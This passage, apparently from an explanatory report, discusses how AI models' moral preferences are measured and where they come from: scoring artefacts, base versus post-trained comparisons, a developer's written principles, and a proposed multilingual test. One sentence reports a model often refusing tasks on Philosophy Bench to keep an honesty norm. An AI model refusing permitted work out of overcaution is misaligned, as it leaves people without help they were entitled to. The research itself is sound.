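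Suppose a model's probability of choosing the clinic over the school is 41.2 percent at one step and 40.9 percent at the next. The curve falls if it is scored by probability. At temperature zero, the model picks the school both times, so the curve stays flat and passes. On another measure, which scores how closely a curve follows a steady trend and isn't affected by small dips, the base model scored 0.964 and the post-trained model 0.957. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that post-training created the model's preferences or made them more coherent. Both are versions of the same model, so the comparison also can't show whether post-training makes different companies' models more alike.

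Developers' written principles explain differences between models better than they explain agreement. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. On Philosophy Bench, Claude differed most from other models on honesty, often refusing a task rather than breaking the honesty norm. This match suggests that the constitution had an effect, but Anthropic's models differ from others in many other ways. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model with different documents, for example one that puts need first in dividing scarce goods and one that puts total benefit first.

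Comparing prompt languages could help separate these causes, but the evidence so far is anecdotal, such as the informal trial of the giving question in French and Spanish. A better test would give several models the same dilemma many times, in both orders and in languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi. If the models' rankings matched within each language but changed together from one language to the next, shared text would be the likelier cause. If each model kept its own ranking in every language, post-training or the developer's principles would be more likely. Native speakers would have to check the translations, since a word such as "fairness" may suggest equal shares in one language and giving people what they deserve in another.
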